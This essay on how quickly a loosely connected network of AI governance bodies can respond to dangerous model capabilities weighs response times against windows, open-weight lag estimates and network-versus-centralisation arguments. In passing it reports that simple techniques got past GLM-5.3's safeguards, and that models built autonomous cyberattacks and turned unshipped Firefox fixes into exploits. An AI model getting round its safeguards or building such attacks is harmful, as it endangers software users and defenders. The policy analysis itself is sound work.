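# Can Loosely Coordinated AI Governance Respond in Time?

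## The bodies that govern AI and how loosely they are connected

AI governance is the work of steering how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments, international organisations, companies and campaigners each run AI governance initiatives, mostly on their own authority and timetable. They exchange information and sign joint statements, but with few exceptions they cannot tell each other what to do. Whether they can react quickly enough when a new model turns out to have a dangerous ability, or when a government rewrites its rules, depends first on which bodies are involved and what they exchange.

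### Who is involved

National AI institutes, the bodies closest to the technology, are government teams that test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Britain set up the first. Their powers differ a good deal. Onikepe (2024) noted in *Interoperability in AI Governance* that the British institute exists to inform policy and cannot regulate, while its EU counterpart can. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including Kenya, Japan, the United States and the EU, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member.

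Sector regulators are older agencies that deal with AI when it enters their field. The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, enforces a May 2025 law that gives online platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, after someone reports that they were published without consent. Lawmakers write the rules that such agencies enforce, and most US lawmaking on AI happens below the federal level. Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025*, an annual survey from an Indian think tank, counted more than 70 AI laws passed in at least 27 US states that year.

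In general, the bodies that govern AI cannot bind one another. The main exception is the European Union, whose AI Act applies in every member state. But national authorities do much of the enforcement, and Takshashila found that only three member states had designated both kinds of authority the Act calls for, one to approve the bodies that certify products and one to police products on the market.

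Outside the EU, international bodies mostly write texts. The OECD, a group of mainly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019. The G7, a group of seven large economies, produced a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI. Standards bodies turn principles into technical detail. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two big international standards organisations, has members from 59 countries (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025, *Network architecture for global AI policy*).

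Companies have their own groups. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's testimony to a US congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). Lawfare reports that most of these firms, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which was formed in December 2025 to build shared tools and standards. Campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations work by persuasion, sometimes by taking part in official discussions. *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), by the non-governmental organisation ICT4Peace, reports that the summit's working group on governance brought together 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society groups.

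Many of these bodies share members and outlook, but not all do. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, classified fifteen institutions and instruments by membership rules and purpose. The Western-led ones tended to focus on rights and safety, and usually limited membership by region or shared values. China's proposed WAICO, announced in July 2025, would admit any sovereign state and put development first. They also scored each case from 0 to 5 on how much formal structure it had, such as a charter, a budget or voting rules. The EU AI Act scored 5, the network of AI institutes 3 and WAICO 1.

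### What passes between them

The national institutes share test methods and results. In July 2025 their network published its third joint testing exercise, on AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Members do not have to change anything domestically in response to the findings of these exercises.

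Companies voluntarily share warnings with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what member firms agreed in March 2025 to exchange: flaws in their models, such as ways to get round the safeguards; threats from people trying to break into or manipulate the models; and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that firms have shared all three kinds of information and that this helped them improve their security, though the Forum is reporting on its own scheme.

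The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns in an issue brief against treating information sharing and incident reporting as the same thing. Information sharing can run in any direction and can start before anything has gone wrong. An incident report comes after the event, within a set period, and usually goes from a company to an authority. Even where a law requires the company to file the report, the authority that receives it usually still has to decide what to do, if anything, and an authority in another country may never see it.

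Members of the World Trade Organization must also notify each other of draft technical regulations that could significantly affect trade and that depart from international standards, which can include rules on AI products. Other members can then comment. Estonia's standards body, EVS, accepts comments for 40 days after it publishes a notification, according to its *TBT notifications*. The government that drafted the rule must take the comments into account but can then pass the rule unchanged.

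Joint statements impose the fewest obligations. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the declaration that closed the Paris summit of February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign and faced no penalty, and signatories would face none for ignoring the declaration. Declarations, codes and commitments that carry no legal penalty are called soft law.

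Soft law can still spread widely, as two cases traced by Kerry and colleagues show. In 2016 Japan proposed that the G7 study AI. The G7 passed the job to the OECD, which adopted its principles in 2019, and the G20 then used them for its own declaration. In 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, Japan opened the G7's "Hiroshima process" on generative AI. The White House obtained voluntary promises from leading developers, and these became the basis for the G7 code of conduct late that year. In 2024 the OECD finished developing a system for companies to report on how they follow the code. The first text took three years and the second less than one, and no central body drove either. Kerry and colleagues favour this kind of network and present these cases as a success. But the cases show how fast governments can agree on a text, which doesn't establish how fast anyone can restrain a dangerous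 model.

Some soft law later gains legal effect. Technical standards are voluntary on their own, but the EU AI Act lets companies use certain standards to show that they comply with the law, which makes the contents of those standards very important to companies.

### From no contact to a single authority

If two regulators in different countries learn in the same week that a new model is unusually good at finding security holes in software, what happens next depends on the arrangement between them.

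| Arrangement | What the two regulators do | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Each tests the model alone and never hears what the other found | Nobody |
| Exchange of information | The first sends its test results to the second | Nobody; the second can put them in a drawer |
| Soft law | Both have signed a declaration promising to consult each other, and perhaps they do | Both, by their own promise, with no penalty for breaking it |
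| Binding duty on one matter | A treaty makes the first notify the second within a fixed time | The first must notify; the second still makes up its own mind |
| Single authority | One body orders both to restrict the model | Both |

Under loose coordination, separate bodies exchange information and influence each other through soft law, but none can bind the others and no one runs the whole system. Centralisation means giving one body authority over the others on a given matter. Governments can centralise one decision without centralising the rest, as EU members did when they accepted common rules for AI products while keeping their own armies, police forces and research budgets. A binding duty to notify lies somewhere between loose coordination and centralisation, because it requires a government to share information but doesn't otherwise limit what it can do.

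AI governance is what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no hierarchy among them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004, in an article about the ownership of plant genes. In *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, Geith proposes describing any such complex by its scale (how many institutions), diversity (how varied they are), density (how much they overlap) and hierarchy (whether some outrank others). A later study by Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, which Guey and colleagues summarise, coded more than a hundred international AI institutions. It found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour. For speed of response, the weak division of labour may be the most troubling finding. If several bodies do roughly the same job, it isn't obvious which should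 move first, and each can reasonably assume that another is handling the problem.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the label "regime complex" fits the governance of ordinary commercial AI well enough but fails for the most advanced systems. On this view, American export controls on chips and China's drive to make its own are opposed security policies rather than overlapping institutions working on a shared problem. If so, better links between institutions would not help much, because the two sides want incompatible things. The argument is strong on chips but seems overstated as a description of everything the two countries do about advanced AI. They do have some links, though thin ones. China signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Kerry and colleagues note that Washington and Beijing each backed the other's AI resolution at the UN.

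*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, makes a related complaint. The reviewer objects that Maas keeps writing about what "we" should do, when states, international institutions and technology companies differ so much in what they can do and what they want. Talk of "the system" responding calls for the same caution, because a response is always an action by a particular body, which the others may or may not follow.

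### Two kinds of change

Loosely connected governing bodies may have to react to a new AI capability or to a policy change elsewhere, and these are quite different problems.

New AI capabilities often appear without warning, and sometimes surprise even the developer. Kerry and colleagues point out that the people who built large language models did not expect their skill at writing computer code. Somebody has to discover a new ability, through testing or an incident, and then convince others that it is real. Once the ability exists, it raises much the same worry across countries, and diplomacy cannot remove it. Nobody can recall the model if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters.

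Responding quickly is nearly always better when a dangerous AI capability appears, but not always when another government changes its policy. A policy change is public and has a text, an author and usually an effective date, so other governments can read it, object to it, copy it or wait for it to be withdrawn. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips, with limited quotas for about 150 countries in the middle tier. As Takshashila recounts, the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before it had taken effect. A middle-tier government that had rushed to change its computing plans would have wasted four months' work.

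Of the links described above, joint tests, company warnings and incident reports are mainly ways of learning about capabilities, while notices of draft rules are ways of learning about policy. But a change in policy can make it harder to learn about capabilities. The US government lost one of its ways of hearing about new capabilities early when President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers to disclose the training of their largest models.

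### How many initiatives there are

The largest current count comes from the OECD's Policy Navigator, a database of public AI policies. *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, the OECD's documentation for a tool built on the database, reports that it holds 2,297 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions. Official contact points in each government submit the entries voluntarily. OECD analysts and the contact points check the entries, but no one evaluates whether the policies work.

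The OECD's earlier announcement, *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, gave a figure of just over 1,300, but some of the increase of about a thousand since then comes from better record-keeping. The database was due to absorb a batch of entries from a separate EU monitoring project in late 2025, as *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025) explains, and staff looked for missing initiatives before they released the new tool. The OECD also defines "initiative" broadly, with categories that include research funding, electricity supply for data centres and computer skills in schools. Most programmes of that sort would have no part in responding to a dangerous model.

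The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to sort more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and similar documents by the risks they cover, drawing on a March 2026 snapshot of an archive kept at Georgetown University. Most of the documents come from the United States, and the initiative's researchers warn in *AI Governance Map* against treating them as representative of AI governance worldwide. Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg arrived at a little over a hundred because they counted institutions and left out national policies. In rough terms, there are thousands of policies and documents and perhaps a hundred or so international bodies. The number of international bodies is more useful for judging the capacity to respond, together with the number of national regulators and institutes that have staff to spare.

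Another kind of mapping shows how the parts of AI governance fit together. In April 2026 the think tanks Brookings, in Washington, and CEPS, in Brussels, held a closed discussion of one example, Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft published jointly with Microsoft. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes the discussion. The draft arranges governance documents in a "stack", from the most abstract (international declarations) at the top, through legislation, to technical standards at the bottom. Between 2020 and 2025 the stack grew from eight layers to fifteen, so the variety of instruments nearly doubled, though the layer count doesn't show how their total number changed.

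The draft also sorts instruments into "anchors", which others build on, and "hooks", which build on them. The reporting system for the G7 code of conduct is an anchor for documents on managing risk, and it becomes a hook when someone connects it to the transparency duties in the EU AI Act. The hope is that well-connected rules can stay coherent without becoming identical. People at the discussion mostly liked this approach and agreed that the number of instruments was not in itself the problem. They worried more about the effort of reconciling overlapping requirements, which falls hardest on small organisations. They also asked for the maps to be kept up to date, because AI governance can change in a week. One official said that their government updated its policy about every six months.

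Maps of this kind help a company work out whether complying with one framework will satisfy another, but they are less useful to a regulator who has just seen an alarming test result and needs to know whom to call. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an online review of 21 prominent AI policies and frameworks, checked each document against a list of risks. In nearly nine out of ten cases, the document either omitted the risk or mentioned it without requiring anything of anyone. The scoring involves judgement and the sample is small, so the proportion is only a rough guide. But mechanisms for coordinating in a crisis were among eleven topics with almost no coverage in any of the 21 documents.

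## How to tell whether a response came in time

*Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2025), an article in the Journal of European Public Policy, sets out a way to time how long an organisation takes to recognise a crisis, decide on measures and implement them. It applies this three-stage method to the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The method needs only a small change to fit AI governance.

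The measured delay in responding to the Ebola outbreak depends heavily on the starting date. According to Busby, Grépin and Youde's *Ebola* (2016), the World Health Organization received official notice of cases in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until early August. Measuring from the declaration would leave out at least four months. By February 2016 the disease had infected more than 28,000 people and killed over 11,000. Busby and colleagues add that the late response still prevented the worst scenarios, so a response can be very valuable even when it comes too late.

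The three-stage method also considers how precise and how binding a measure is. Otherwise an organisation could score well by quickly publishing a vague appeal. Assessments of AI governance are especially prone to this mistake because so much of its output is soft law. If several governments issue a statement of concern about a model in the same week that one government orders its withdrawal, only the order changes what the developer is allowed to do. It makes sense to record the dates of both the first statement and the first measure with any effect. An effective measure doesn't have to be legally required, since a company that voluntarily restricts access to its own model has an immediate effect.

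### Adding a stage for telling others

The method times one organisation at a time. In AI governance, the body that notices a danger often can't do much about it. The findings of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, have to reach someone with the power to regulate. That calls for a separate stage:

**response time = noticing + telling + deciding + acting**

The response time starts at the first usable sign of the change, such as a test result or an incident. Noticing ends when an organization accepts that the sign is real, and telling ends when the news reaches an organization with the power to respond. Deciding ends with the choice of a measure. Acting ends when the measure takes effect, which may be long after it is announced.

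A response is timely if the response time is shorter than the response window, which is the time before the change causes harm or can no longer be contained. Both must be measured from the same moment. If a developer discovers an ability two months before releasing the model, those two months count towards both the response time and the response window.

Suppose that an institute needs two weeks to test a model and one week to inform a foreign government, which takes six weeks to choose a restriction and eight more to bring it into force. The total is 17 weeks, or about four months. That would be fast enough if an uncontrolled copy of the ability appeared after six months, but too slow if it appeared after two. These numbers are invented, but two weeks of testing is realistic. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models,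 puts one of METR's evaluations at one to two weeks at least.

When several governments are involved, whose response time matters depends on the policy measure. If one government can solve the problem alone, for example because the developer is in its territory, what matters is how quickly the fastest capable government acts. If a restriction works only when every government adopts it, what matters is how quickly the slowest one does.

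### Estimating the window

The text of a policy change usually sets the window for responding, either with a deadline for comments or with the date the rule takes effect. The US chip rule of January 2025 gave other governments until May to prepare.

There is no fixed deadline for responding to a new capability, so the time available has to be estimated from how long other developers take to match it. Rival companies may need very little time. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made exceptional jumps on AISI's simulated attacks. But a company that keeps its model closed can still add safeguards or cut off users, and a government can order it to. Once a model's weights are open, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The time open-weight models take to catch up is therefore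 a better guide to how long a capability can be contained.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag using a common index of general ability. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high to when the weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. He also gives lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo.

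Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December only because another 29 days had passed. The figure to use for a response window is the earlier one, 64 days, because anyone could download the model from that point on.

Others have measured the lag on narrower abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of software tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. AISI ran its own hacking tests, using short tasks and "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the model tries to break into.

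| Estimate | Ability compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, five releases | General ability | 64 to 175 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of software tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, for the model GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag varies by ability as well as by model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind in general ability. In hacking it was about five months behind, since AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) matched it with a closed model from June. A government worried about cyberattacks would have underestimated its time to respond if it had relied on the index of general ability.

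Open-weight models' lag in hacking seems to have narrowed and then levelled off. AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and in December 2026 it judged that the later range of 4 to 7 months had broadly held. On software tasks, Mozilla calculated that the task length open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates had continued, open models would have caught up in about eleven months. That forecast looks doubtful because METR's more recent figure for the frontier, discussed below, shows faster doubling than either rate.

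These lags start at public release, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer that warns a government before release therefore gives it a longer window than the table suggests. But criminals only need a model good enough for the job, even if it is worse than the best one.

The months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 illustrate the difference. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could defend their software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, about four months after the Mythos announcement, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could also build complete attacks by itself.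 According to Anthropic, this ended the defenders' head start. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

Barry's estimate of six or seven months implies a longer window. By that estimate, GLM-5.3 in August was level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its judgement should be treated with a little caution. But both findings can be right, because a model can be weaker than Mythos Preview overall and still build working attacks. The shorter figure of four months is safer for planning a response.

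Finding a vulnerability also doesn't close it. Software makers often publish a fix before the update reaches users, leaving a period called the patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped. For about $1,000 of computing, the model developed an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who loaded a web page. The attack worked on six recent Firefox releases. Defenders may thus have months to prepare for an AI capability but far less time to deal with each flaw. A group of agencies that confers once a month could prepare for the capability in time and still respond much too late to individual flaws.

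### How far models advance during a response

Models keep improving while governments deliberate, so a policy designed for one generation of models may first apply to another. The best-known yardstick for that improvement is METR's time horizon, introduced in March 2025. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours to finish a task of that length.

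In November 2026, METR estimated that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In January, it had put the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months (METR, 2026).

Estimates of progress in hacking have also become faster. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

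If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d* in *t* months. For the estimates above, this gives:

| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | In 12 months | In 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 3-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 4.7 months (AISI on hacking, February 2026) | 2.4-fold | 6-fold | 34-fold |
| 7 months (METR's earlier trend, upper end) | 1.8-fold | 3-fold | 11-fold |
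| 8 months (AISI on hacking, November 2025) | 1.7-fold | 3-fold | 8-fold |

If METR's latest trend holds, models will be able to complete tasks ten times as long by the time a rule takes effect one year after the first warning sign, and a hundred times as long if the rule takes two years.

The doubling time is more reliable than any particular model's horizon. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow tenfold in a year, and a 10% error in the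 doubling time would still leave growth of between 8-fold and 13-fold.

A model that can do tasks ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AIs. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

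A time horizon ten times as long doesn't mean a model is ten times as dangerous. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them automatically. Horizons are very different in other kinds of work, and METR reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Danger also depends on what the task is, who can use the model and how well the targets are defended. An hour spent breaking into a hospital's network could do far more harm than a day of bookkeeping, which may do none.

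The 50% success rate is also hard to interpret as a measure of risk. It is too low for a business that needs reliability but may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Retrying doesn't always help, though. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to the length of its time horizon, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Direct tests of a dangerous ability are better evidence, and they show sudden jumps. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a small company network with weak defences. AISI then built harder simulations, the hardest of which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run with their safeguards switched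 off. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time. A government that had planned around a smooth doubling curve could easily have been unprepared for this jump.

### Responding too late or too early

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. The table above shows how the problem can get worse even if officials respond as quickly as before. If a response takes a year, task length triples between the first sign and the remedy when the doubling time is seven months, and grows tenfold when it is 3.6 months.

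Governments that act sooner risk acting before they understand what they are dealing with. David Collingridge described this difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what controls it needs. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. The late stage is worse for open-weight models than Collingridge described, because some forms of control are permanently lost.

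Timing the stages separately makes the dilemma easier to handle, because it shows how long a government can afford to go on investigating:

**time for noticing = response window − (telling + deciding + acting)**

In the invented example, telling, deciding and acting took 15 weeks. With a window of 26 weeks, the institute would have 11 weeks to check its findings, repeat the tests and hear from sceptics, but with a window of 17 weeks it would have only two. Preparation that shortens these later stages reduces the risk of acting too late. It also reduces the risk of acting too early, because governments that can decide and act quickly can wait for better evidence.

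If the evidence is still unclear when that time runs out, a government can compare the loss from a restriction that proves unnecessary (*C*) with the net benefit of acting now if the danger is real (*H*). Acting is worthwhile on average when the probability that the danger is real exceeds *C*/(*C* + *H*). If *H* is nine times *C*, any probability above 10% is enough. Estimates of *H* will be rough, and people who disagree about AI risk will mostly disagree about this number. But a government can partly control *C*. Delaying a release by two weeks does less damage than a ban and is easier to reverse, so weaker evidence can justify it. Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to correct later. The World Health Organization lacked a milder option in 2014 because its rules provided for a full international emergency and no intermediate level of alert, which probably made waiting more attractive.

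To judge a system over time, one has to count false alarms as well as delays, because counting only delays would always favour an institute that warns about everything. Suppose that five dangerous capabilities appear over some period. One institute issues 20 warnings, which cover all five and include 15 false alarms. Another issues four, of which three are right and one is false, so it misses two dangers but raises 14 fewer false alarms. If each false alarm does harm *C* and each miss does harm *H*, the first institute does better whenever *H* is more than seven times *C*.

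It can be hard to say which warnings were false. If a government restricts a model and no attack follows, either the danger was never real or the restriction worked. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that some critics dismissed Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview as overblown or as a publicity stunt. The absence of a disaster wouldn't settle that argument. Independent testing is a fairer check, and AISI's tests confirmed the model's cyberattack ability. It is much harder to tell whether the limits prevented any attacks.

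A useful log would therefore record, for every warning, when each of the four stages ended, the estimated window, whether later tests confirmed the claim, and what the response cost. It should also include dangers that nobody warned about, because otherwise an institute that never issues warnings will look accurate. The log should cover policy changes too. A government that had rebuilt its computing plans around the short-lived US chip rule would have to record a false alarm, even though it had read the rule correctly.

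## Whether a network or a central body responds faster

Nobody seems to have compared how quickly a network of governing bodies and a central authority respond to the same problem. Writers on both sides argue from history instead, and political scientists have studied how quickly particular international organisations act. This work suggests that networks are better at noticing a danger and spreading the news. A central body would be better at getting many governments to take the same step, but only if it already existed and its members could not easily block it.

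### The case for a network

Kerry and colleagues make the boldest claim for networks. They call networked governance "the singular form of international cooperation that can respond" to the pace of AI, and they think efforts to consolidate it are premature.

Kerry and colleagues argue that AI is too varied, and changes too quickly, for a single government or organisation to follow all of it. If many bodies work in parallel, some will probably be looking in the right place when something happens, and if one stalls, the others carry on. They also consider overlap useful, because several bodies attempting the same job are in effect experimenting with how to do it. News also travels quickly where there are many connections. They cite Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that ties the effects of a network to the square of the number of members. Ten institutes that all talk to each other have 45 connections,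 and twenty have 190.

They add that small groups of similar countries, such as the G7, have proved more agile than large ones, and that bureaucracy and rivalry between states could slow a larger or more centralised structure. But that is mostly an argument for small groups, and a network isn't always smaller than a central body.

Their main evidence on speed is the reaction to ChatGPT. They say a "six-month span" of response produced the Hiroshima process, the White House commitments, the Bletchley Declaration and the codes of conduct. Six months is roughly the time between the first of these and the last. The full response took about eleven months, from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to the signing of the Bletchley Declaration at the start of November 2023. That is still quick for a text that 28 countries signed, but all of these measures were soft law.

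### How far the internet comparison holds

Kerry and colleagues take the internet as their model, which has no central governing body. Data moves by whichever path is fastest, and a failure at one point doesn't stop the traffic. A loose group of organisations maintains the shared technical standards, and one of them, ICANN, manages domain names. When the United States gave up its formal link with ICANN, a new scheme made the board accountable to "the stakeholders of the internet", and the system kept working. Kerry took part in that reform, first as a US official and later as a lawyer.

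They acknowledge some limits to the comparison. AI raises many more public policy questions than moving data does. The internet also helped harmful information spread, and engineers had to add security and privacy afterwards.

A more basic difference is that routing data requires no agreement on goals. Spare routes speed up a message because its destination is already set, any route will do, and nobody along the way has to decide whether it should arrive. Governments that write a joint rule have to agree on its purpose, and they can sign the same text without doing so. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of fairness, a principle that every G20 member supports. It reports that when the principle was applied to facial recognition, the EU's version involved banning the technology, while China permitted systems that recognise people's ethnicity, in the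 name of social stability. More channels between Brussels and Beijing would have sped up communication without bringing the two policies any closer.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes internet governance as diffuse, with separate venues for technical standards, cybercrime, human rights and warfare. The UN's Internet Governance Forum discusses several of these together but has no mandate to consolidate principles or negotiate agreements. The network has done well at technical standards, where everyone gains from using the same ones. But dangerous AI capabilities have more in common with cybercrime and cyberwarfare, where some governments want what others want to prevent.

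Adding governments to a network makes a timely response more likely if action by any one of them is enough, but less likely if all of them have to act. Suppose that ten governments each have an independent 20% chance of acting within the response window. If only one needs to act, the chance of success is 89%. If all ten have to act, the chance is only 35%, even if each government has a 90% chance of acting. The 89% figure is optimistic because it assumes independence, and governments that each expect another to deal with the problem may all fail together.

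One capable institute can discover a dangerous capability on everyone's behalf and warn the others. But a single holdout can undo the others' efforts to stop developers from moving to whichever country has the weakest rules. Kerry and colleagues recognise a similar bottleneck in military AI, where they say no broader consensus is possible until the United States and China agree. Adding forums doesn't remove this single point of failure.

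### Six considerations from the history of treaties

Cihon and colleagues wrote their paper before ChatGPT was released, but it remains the most systematic comparison of the two approaches. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment. From the history of such arrangements they draw six considerations that all affect speed, though only one is directly about it.

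| Consideration | Which side it favours | Likely effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | Central body | It can settle conflicts between rules that otherwise drag on |
| Efficiency and participation | Central body | Scarce experts work in one place instead of several |
| Slowness and brittleness | Network | A new central body takes years to set up and may adapt badly |
| Breadth against depth | Network | Willing states can go ahead without the reluctant ones |
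| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Moving an issue elsewhere can end a deadlock or start a delay |
| Policy coordination | Depends on design | A central body aligns policies sooner; networks may take decades |

The evidence of slowness comes mostly from treaty negotiations. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. AI looks especially hard to negotiate over, because a few states have far more at stake than the rest and companies know much more than governments do.

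These figures are a strong argument against founding a central body during an emergency. They are weaker evidence about how a central body would perform once it was running, because they measure how long governments take to bargain. The two rounds of trade talks differed largely in the number of governments involved, and a network of 125 governments that wanted a joint rule would face much the same problem.

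A central body may later prove brittle, because an institution stable enough to have real power may be unable to change when the problem changes. Cihon and colleagues mention the International Labour Organization, which had great difficulty in the 1990s reforming how it makes rules. They also worry that the public failure of a flagship AI body would discredit better proposals for years, or that a useless one would survive and block them. A network fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. Still, Cihon and colleagues regard brittleness as a matter of design rather than an inherent flaw of central bodies, because expiry dates or scheduled renegotiation can reduce the danger.

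Refrigerants are the best example of what a network loses by having nobody in charge. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons as a substitute for chemicals that damage it. Hydrofluorocarbons are also potent greenhouse gases, so the treaty undermined the aims of other environmental treaties. Governments took almost three decades to agree on an amendment. AI rules could conflict in a similar way, for example if one body pushed developers to publish their models' weights to promote openness while another was trying to contain a capability.

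But a powerful central body can also slow down other institutions. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures because they feared conflict with World Trade Organization rules. A strong AI authority might similarly delay a national regulator that could have acted sooner alone.

Cihon and colleagues' efficiency argument is mainly about cost. Each body has to hire its own machine-learning specialists, and small states and campaign groups cannot afford to attend every meeting. The effect on speed is indirect but probably important. If a dozen organisations each have two people who can read an evaluation report, the report may be delayed at every one.

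Treaties face a trade-off between how many countries join and how much each must do. Negotiators weakened the legal obligations in the Paris climate agreement so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval. A central AI body that needed every major power would face similar pressure to weaken its members' obligations. It might then respond quickly, but with measures that require little of anyone. The alternative is to begin with a group large enough to matter and let others join later, which is easier when no single institution has to include everybody.

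"Forum shopping" means choosing the institution that suits one's purpose, or moving an issue out of one that doesn't. For example, Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. The United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, and the negotiations moved to the OECD. The resulting Global Partnership on AI started work in 2020 with 15 members. A central forum with a veto could have ended the proposal, but the network revived it within about a year. However, Roberts and colleagues found in 2024 that the partnership had made little progress towards agreement on meaningful governance initiatives.

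Forum shopping can also waste time. A company that dislikes one forum's proposals can put its effort into another. Cihon and colleagues note that forum shopping works best for the powerful, particularly the United States, and could stall rules on urgent AI problems.

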